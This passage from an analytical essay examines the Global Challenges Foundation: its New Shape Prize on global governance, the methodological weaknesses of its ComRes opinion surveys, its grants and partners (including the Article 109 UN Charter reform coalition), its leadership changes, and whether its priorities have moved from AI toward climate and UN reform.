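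The results support him, because the jury gave the same award to a binding plan that the great powers would almost certainly reject and to two non-binding plans that would be easier to start. The criteria cannot determine which kind of plan is better, so the judges had to rely on their own views. In March 2017, when Ivanova was an ambassador for the competition, she said in WNYC's *Win $1 Million For Your Bright Idea To Fix The World* that she wanted citizens, NGOs and businesses to take part in world institutions alongside states. All three winning models give such groups a formal role. This is no sign of unfairness, since many reformers share her view and she was one judge among several, but a jury with other views could have defended a very different result.

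Before Evanoff wrote, two people from the foundation had made points at the Forum that bear on his objection. Carin Ism, its executive director, treated the entries as building blocks that groups would refine and combine. If the jury was choosing starting points, a misplaced award does less harm. Johan Rockström, the environmental scientist on its board, said that governance of catastrophic risks must be operational, legitimate, viable and scalable. These demands are sensible, but judging a proposal against them on paper takes as much guesswork as judging it against the original seven criteria. Ism's answer is better, and it makes the prize's value depend on what happened to the entries afterwards.

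### After Stockholm

The foundation planned working groups on reforming existing institutions, creating new ones, governing outside traditional politics and building a movement for reform. The groups had about five months to develop their models, and the most promising would be shown at the first Paris Peace Forum in November 2018. Accounts from that year describe these plans, but it is unclear what the groups finished or what came of showing it in Paris.

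The winners kept working on their subjects. López-Claros, Dahl and Groff expanded their entry into a book for Cambridge University Press. A law school dean who endorsed the book thought its vision "well within reach". As of 2026, the UN Charter has not been revised, and the permanent members of the Security Council retain their vetoes.

Samarasinghe co-founded Together First, a movement of NGOs that campaigns for a more inclusive and effective global system. In her *Remarks to the Coalition for the UN We Need Global Town Hall* (2021), she also described her work on the UN's public consultation for its 75th anniversary. The consultation was close in spirit to her entry, but consulting people is a much smaller step than giving them half the votes, and states still control the UN's agencies.

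Zanganehpour had founded a company, Swae, before the final, and his entry uses Swae's software as the model for the drafting tool, so that part of his proposal already existed in some form. The global identity system and the world parliament of citizens that he also proposed do not exist.

The prize has not yet succeeded by the foundation's own standard, though eight years is not long for rebuilding the UN. The foundation had asked for models that states could adopt in the foreseeable future, and had promised to support the winners "ultimately towards implementation", as Fundit's *New Shape Prize* records.

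### What people told the pollsters

The foundation also commissioned opinion surveys. The first large one appeared in May 2017, while the competition was still open. In *8 in 10 people now see climate change as a “catastrophic risk”*, Laurie Goering (2017) reported for the Thomson Reuters Foundation that 84 per cent of respondents considered climate change a global catastrophic risk. *The Independent* reported that seven in ten Britons supported a "world government".

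The polling company ComRes interviewed 8,101 people aged 18 to 64 online in eight countries. Its summary, the *Global Challenges Foundation Global Risks Survey* (2017), reports that 61 per cent thought the world was less secure than two years earlier, 85 per cent wanted UN reform and 71 per cent wanted a new supranational organisation. Mats Andersson, the foundation's vice chairman, told Goering there was a "huge gap" between what people expected of politicians on the environment and what politicians were doing, as Texas Climate News (2017) also reported.

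*The Independent*'s headline misdescribed the survey question. ComRes had told respondents that a supranational organisation "does not replace national governments" but puts global interests above those of states. It gave the European Union, NATO and the United Nations as examples, then asked whether people wanted a new one to make "enforceable global decisions" about global risks. NATO decides by consensus and most UN resolutions are not binding, so a respondent could easily have said yes while imagining another body like the UN.

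ComRes also asked whether the current system of nearly 200 sovereign states can make the decisions that global risks require. The result was more surprising. The percentages below come from the counts in ComRes's detailed tables.

| Country | Want a new supranational body | Think the current system is capable |
|---|---|---|
| India | 84% | 78% |
| China | 78% | 76% |
| South Africa | 76% | 57% |
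| United Kingdom | 69% | 43% |
| Brazil | 69% | 51% |
| United States | 67% | 52% |
| Australia | 65% | 38% |
| Germany | 62% | 35% |
| All eight | 71% | 54% |

Support for a new body was lowest in Germany, where trust in the current system was also lowest, and highest in India, where at least 62 per cent of respondents must have answered favourably about both. If most supporters shared the foundation's view that present institutions cannot cope, support should have been highest where trust was lowest. People can consistently believe that the current system works and want to add to it. But much of the 71 per cent may reflect general goodwill towards international institutions, which would be weaker evidence for the foundation's case.

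The samples are another reason for caution. ComRes weighted them by age, gender and region, but not by education. It classed 89 per cent of respondents in India and 74 per cent in China, the two most enthusiastic countries, as highly educated.

ComRes also asked whether respondents agreed that AI could be a global catastrophic risk, which it defined as an event that could affect at least a tenth of the world's population. It described AI as something that "could gain superhuman knowledge" and make independent decisions that might threaten humanity. Fewer respondents agreed about AI than about climate change. The wording invited agreement, because the description of AI already included the threat and the definition used "affect", which is much weaker than "kill", the word in the foundation's 2016 report.

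In April 2018 ComRes repeated the survey with 10,030 adults and added Russia and Sweden. Savanta, which now publishes the ComRes results, reports that politically motivated violence had become the most widespread concern, at 88 per cent, and that AI was again among the risks covered. In *Survey on global governance finds continued support for supranational decision-making*, Democracy Without Borders welcomed the results as a sign that people increasingly favoured supranational decisions. China Daily (2017) reported an earlier rise in the United States, where support for a new body had grown from 49 per cent in a similar survey in 2014 to 67 per cent. Two surveys are too few to establish a trend, especially if the wording changed between them.

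### Support in principle and binding decisions

It is easier to support enforceable decisions in general than to obey a particular one. ComRes did not describe a decision that would hurt the respondent's own country, or explain who would enforce it. In June 2016 a majority of British voters chose to leave the European Union, which was the first example in the ComRes definition and the one with the strongest power to bind its members. Less than a year later, 69 per cent of the British sample wanted a new supranational organisation. The sample left out people over 64, who had voted heavily to leave, and some voters may dislike the EU but accept a world body for emergencies. Even so, many Britons who supported the idea in the survey would probably have objected to the organisation's rules.

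The figure on sacrifice has a similar weakness. Goering reported that nearly nine in ten people were ready to change their standard of living to prevent a climate catastrophe. This seems to be based on a question about whether "we should try" to prevent such catastrophes, even if it meant considerable changes to "our" living standards. People can agree that everyone should make an effort and still not accept a higher fuel bill that a majority of other countries voted for.

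The surveys show that a new global institution would not start out unpopular, which matters because the foundation required "civic acceptance" from its prize entrants. To learn whether people would accept binding decisions, a pollster would have to name one, such as a limit on national emissions or a ban on a weapon their country owns, and ask whether their government should comply if it were outvoted.

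## Grants, partners and changes of direction

The New Shape Prize and the opinion surveys were the foundation's own projects. The foundation also commissions research from outside experts and supports organisations that run their own studies and campaigns. This support now makes up most of its visible work. Its *Initiatives* page lists 28 current partners, including the Club of Rome, the Stop Ecocide Foundation and the office of the UN Secretary-General.

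### What the foundation pays for

The partner list gives no amounts. It is unclear how much the foundation spends in a year, how large its usual grant is or what its endowment is now worth. If it kept the founding gift of SEK 500 million invested and spent 4 per cent of it a year, it would have roughly SEK 20 million for everything, including salaries. The true figure could be well above or below that, depending on its investments and any later gifts.

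The largest grant whose size is known went to the Stockholm School of Economics, which received SEK 40 million, or 8 per cent of the founding gift, for a new Global Challenges track in its bachelor's programme in business and economics. The track runs alongside the first two years of the degree and covers the problems on Szombatfalvy's list. The school's president, Lars Strannegård, argued that the school teaches few of Sweden's undergraduates but a large share of the country's future decision-makers. The grant is a reasonable way to reach future leaders of companies and ministries, though any effect on their decisions would take decades to appear and would be very hard to measure. The foundation still lists the school as a partner.

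The foundation spends far less on commissioned research. According to *Five GCR grants from the Global Challenges Foundation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, it paid €10,000 for each of five research overviews. They covered the governance of catastrophic risks in general, weapons of mass destruction, climate and security, complex systems, and the links between natural disasters and political violence. The person who wrote the post was familiar with only two of the authors, both Cambridge researchers, which suggests that the foundation looks beyond the small group of catastrophic risk specialists.

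The first of these overviews suggests exploring "tail risk treaties", under which states would agree in advance to act much faster if early warning signs of a catastrophic change appeared. This bears on Szombatfalvy's complaint about slow negotiations, because states would finish bargaining before the emergency began. They would still have to join voluntarily, but they might accept a demanding duty more readily if it applied only in a situation they hoped would never arise.

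### Oxford and the Earth Statement

The foundation's best-known early partner was the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Stuart Armstrong worked there when he wrote about AI for the 2015 risk report. The Global Priorities Project, which the institute ran with the Centre for Effective Altruism, released the 2016 report. The two reports are the clearest results of the partnership and brought the foundation most of its early press coverage.

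It is unclear what the foundation paid for the reports. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* mentions the foundation only in a long list of organisations with which the institute had "engaged". Its fundraising section reports £1.4 million in new pledges that year and names the Leverhulme Trust and the donor Luke Ding, but not the foundation. The foundation may have paid under a separate arrangement. The institute's absence from the current partner list is not evidence of a change in the foundation's priorities, because Oxford closed the institute in 2024.

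The foundation's climate campaigning also began early. In 2015 it and the Earth League, a network of climate and environmental scientists, issued the Earth Statement, which set out eight points that governments needed to agree on for the Paris climate summit to succeed. Al Gore, Desmond Tutu and Mary Robinson signed it. Governments reached an agreement that December, but many other groups were also pressing for one, so nobody can isolate the statement's effect.

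### How much went to AI

Only one of the known research grants covered AI risk, and only as a small part of a €10,000 overview of how eight hazards are governed. The overview grouped catastrophic uses of AI with asteroids and super-volcanoes as areas with more gaps than effective policy. Soushiant Zanganehpour's prize-winning proposal received $600,000, but it planned to use AI in public deliberation, not to study its dangers.

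The foundation has funded other work on AI governance but has not published the amounts. It funded *Governing AI for the Future of Humanity* (Lozano-Jaramillo, 2025), a policy brief published by the Stimson Center, a think tank in Washington. The brief proposes a Global AI Foresight Network and connects AI with the UN's 2024 declaration on future generations. Lozano-Jaramillo was a graduate student on a youth fellowship, and the foundation had no editorial role.

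*The Global Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) describes a larger project, a research and advisory programme run by the Global Governance Institute with the foundation from 2024 to 2026. The programme looks for gaps in the rules on weapons that can select and attack targets without a human operator. Denise Garcia's chapter in the 2026 risk report covers a similar subject.

There is no sign that the foundation has ever funded technical research on AI safety, meaning work on how to build AI systems that reliably do what people intend. This gap would fit its mission of improving decisions between states and its lack of technical staff. But the same mission gives it good reason to fund research on how states could jointly control the most powerful AI systems, and its known grants include very little such research.

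### From a climate commission to the UN Charter

The Climate Governance Commission, a group of former world leaders, policymakers and scientists, began as the foundation's initiative, according to the Villars Institute's *Reshaping Global Governance to Protect Our Planet*. The foundation published the commission's interim report, *Governing Our Climate Future*, in 2021. By the time the commission published *Governing Our Planetary Emergency* in 2023, its funders also included the Rockefeller Foundation, the Wayfarer Foundation and the Stimson Center. Their support is modest evidence that they found the commission useful, but it doesn't show that any government changed its policy.

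The foundation also published a paper for the commission, *Strengthening the Current Climate Governance System* (Leiva Roesch and Almeida Nobre, 2021), which maps the states and initiatives that already lead on climate. As its title indicates, it aims to improve existing arrangements. Szombatfalvy had hoped for a bolder step in the near term, the creation of a supranational organisation with binding powers over climate change.

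The foundation's support for UN reform is closer to his ambitions. It is one of the funders of the Article 109 Coalition, which wants governments to hold a conference to review the UN Charter, something they have never done. Under Article 109 of the Charter, two-thirds of the General Assembly (129 of the 193 member states) and any nine of the 15 members of the Security Council must vote for such a conference, and no permanent member can veto it.

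The coalition first appeared in Nairobi in May 2024 as the UN Charter Reform Coalition. In *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter*, it gave itself five to ten years. It officially launched in New York on 22 September 2025, during the General Assembly's annual meeting of world leaders. Former prime ministers Helen Clark of New Zealand and Alexander De Croo of Belgium took part. *Article 109 Coalition launches at UNGA* (2025), a press release from the foundation, describes the coalition's three tasks as persuading governments, building a public movement and making Charter reform a normal subject of debate. The foundation has not said how much it contributes. Another funder, Australia's Minderoo Foundation, has pledged A$1.7 million.

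The campaign's approach avoids the veto only at the first step, calling a conference. The conference could recommend a new Security Council, a UN parliamentary assembly or a climate council, but any change to the Charter would still need the consent of all five permanent members. The prize-winning Charter proposal faced the same requirement.

A conference could still be worth holding. Governments would have to state in public which changes they accept, and a permanent member that blocked a proposal with overwhelming support would face some diplomatic consequences. The conference might also agree on smaller corrections, such as removing the Charter's references to the "enemy states" of the Second World War. None of this would create the binding authority that Szombatfalvy wanted. The coalition's supporters also have to take seriously the risk of reopening the Charter, because governments hostile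 to human rights or international courts would have equal votes.

Anja Olin Pape was responsible for the foundation's UN work throughout this period, first as head of multilateral strategies and, from May 2025, as head of programmes. In the new role she remained in charge of UN reform, the governance of global risks, and the links between science and policy. The foundation credits her with leading its efforts to strengthen the UN's capacity to manage global disasters and with building a network of researchers, campaigners and officials, but it does not name any UN decision that resulted.

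In *Anja Olin Pape on Her New Role as Head of Programmes* (2025), an interview on taking the post, Olin Pape said that philanthropy can fund "what's not yet politically possible". The Article 109 campaign fits that description. Her view also makes success hard to judge, because both a patient investment and a hopeless one would probably show no results after several years. The number of governments that publicly commit to a review conference would be a better early measure than the number of events or partners.

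### Who runs it

Szombatfalvy was the foundation's founder and president, and Carin Ism managed it from day to day. She was its general manager by 2016 and its executive director by the time of the New Shape Forum in May 2018. Jens Orback later took over as managing director. He had been a television presenter, Sweden's minister for democracy, integration and gender equality from 2004 to 2006, and head of the Olof Palme International Center. Szombatfalvy died in 2022, ten years after he set up the foundation.

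Orback had become strategic adviser by December 2025, when he signed the foreword to the 2026 risk report. The foundation's staff page, *Organisation*, listed no executive director in the first half of 2026, so it is unclear who, if anyone, held the post in between. Olin Pape became executive director on 1 July 2026 after six years at the foundation, according to its announcement, *Anja Olin Pape appointed new Executive Director of GCF* (2026).

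The board still reflects the founder's profession. The current *Organisation* page lists seven members, four of whom once worked for the Swedish business magazine *Affärsvärlden*. One of the four, chairman Jan Andersson, also led research at an investment bank. Mats Andersson, a former head of Sweden's Fourth National Pension Fund, was vice chairman in 2017 and remains a member. Another member, the diplomat Anna Lindstedt, helped negotiate the Paris Agreement. Johan Rockström left the board in February 2025 to become a senior adviser.

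### Whether the priorities shifted

The foundation's staffing and partnerships partly support the view that it has turned to climate change and UN reform since its 2015 report, which covered twelve risks and discussed AI at length. It has a head of climate and sustainability, Eva Mineur, who came from the Swedish Climate Policy Council in August 2025, but no head of AI. At least eight of its 28 partners work mainly on climate or the environment, and none is an AI safety organisation.

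For a time, the foundation's news pages fit the same pattern. At least five of ten *Updates* from November 2023 to January 2024 concerned climate change, although a UN climate summit took place during that period. Ten *Updates* from July 2025 to January 2026 were more evenly spread. Judging by their titles, three dealt with climate and the environment, three with world institutions and three with war and security, while one announced the new risk report. These counts reflect what the foundation publicised, which may differ from how it spent its money.

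The case against a shift is stronger, because climate change and UN reform were both there from the start. Szombatfalvy put climate change first among the problems in his 2009 book, and did so again when he explained his gift to the Stockholm School of Economics. He also thought that reforming the UN was the logical way to reach a global order. The Earth Statement appeared in the same year as Armstrong's chapter on AI.

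AI was a new concern for the foundation, and the interest in it probably came mainly from Oxford. Szombatfalvy's book never mentions AI, and Fundit's profile of the foundation, from Orback's time, names climate change, other environmental damage and weapons of mass destruction as the main risks. But the Future of Humanity Institute put AI safety and AI strategy at the top of its 2016 review. Oxford was not the only source, since the literature search for the 2015 report had also turned up AI. The foundation kept covering it in later editions.

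The foundation has since given AI a firmer place in how it describes itself, listing it alongside climate change, biodiversity collapse and nuclear weapons in the 2026 announcement of Olin Pape's appointment. Its practical interest in AI is mostly military and is part of a wider expansion of its security work. In *GCF joins Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), the foundation reports two years of work on international law, peace and weapons, including military uses of AI. The consortium, which the Carnegie Corporation of New York runs, had awarded over $5 million to twelve projects before the foundation joined as a funder for the second round.

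The clearer change is in method. The foundation once ran a worldwide competition, and it published a risk report almost every year. The report now appears every two years (Future Earth, 2025), and the foundation relies much more on partners. Population growth and extreme poverty have also become less prominent. Fundit's profile still listed both as worsening the main risks, but the 2026 announcement mentions neither, and no staff member is named as responsible for either.
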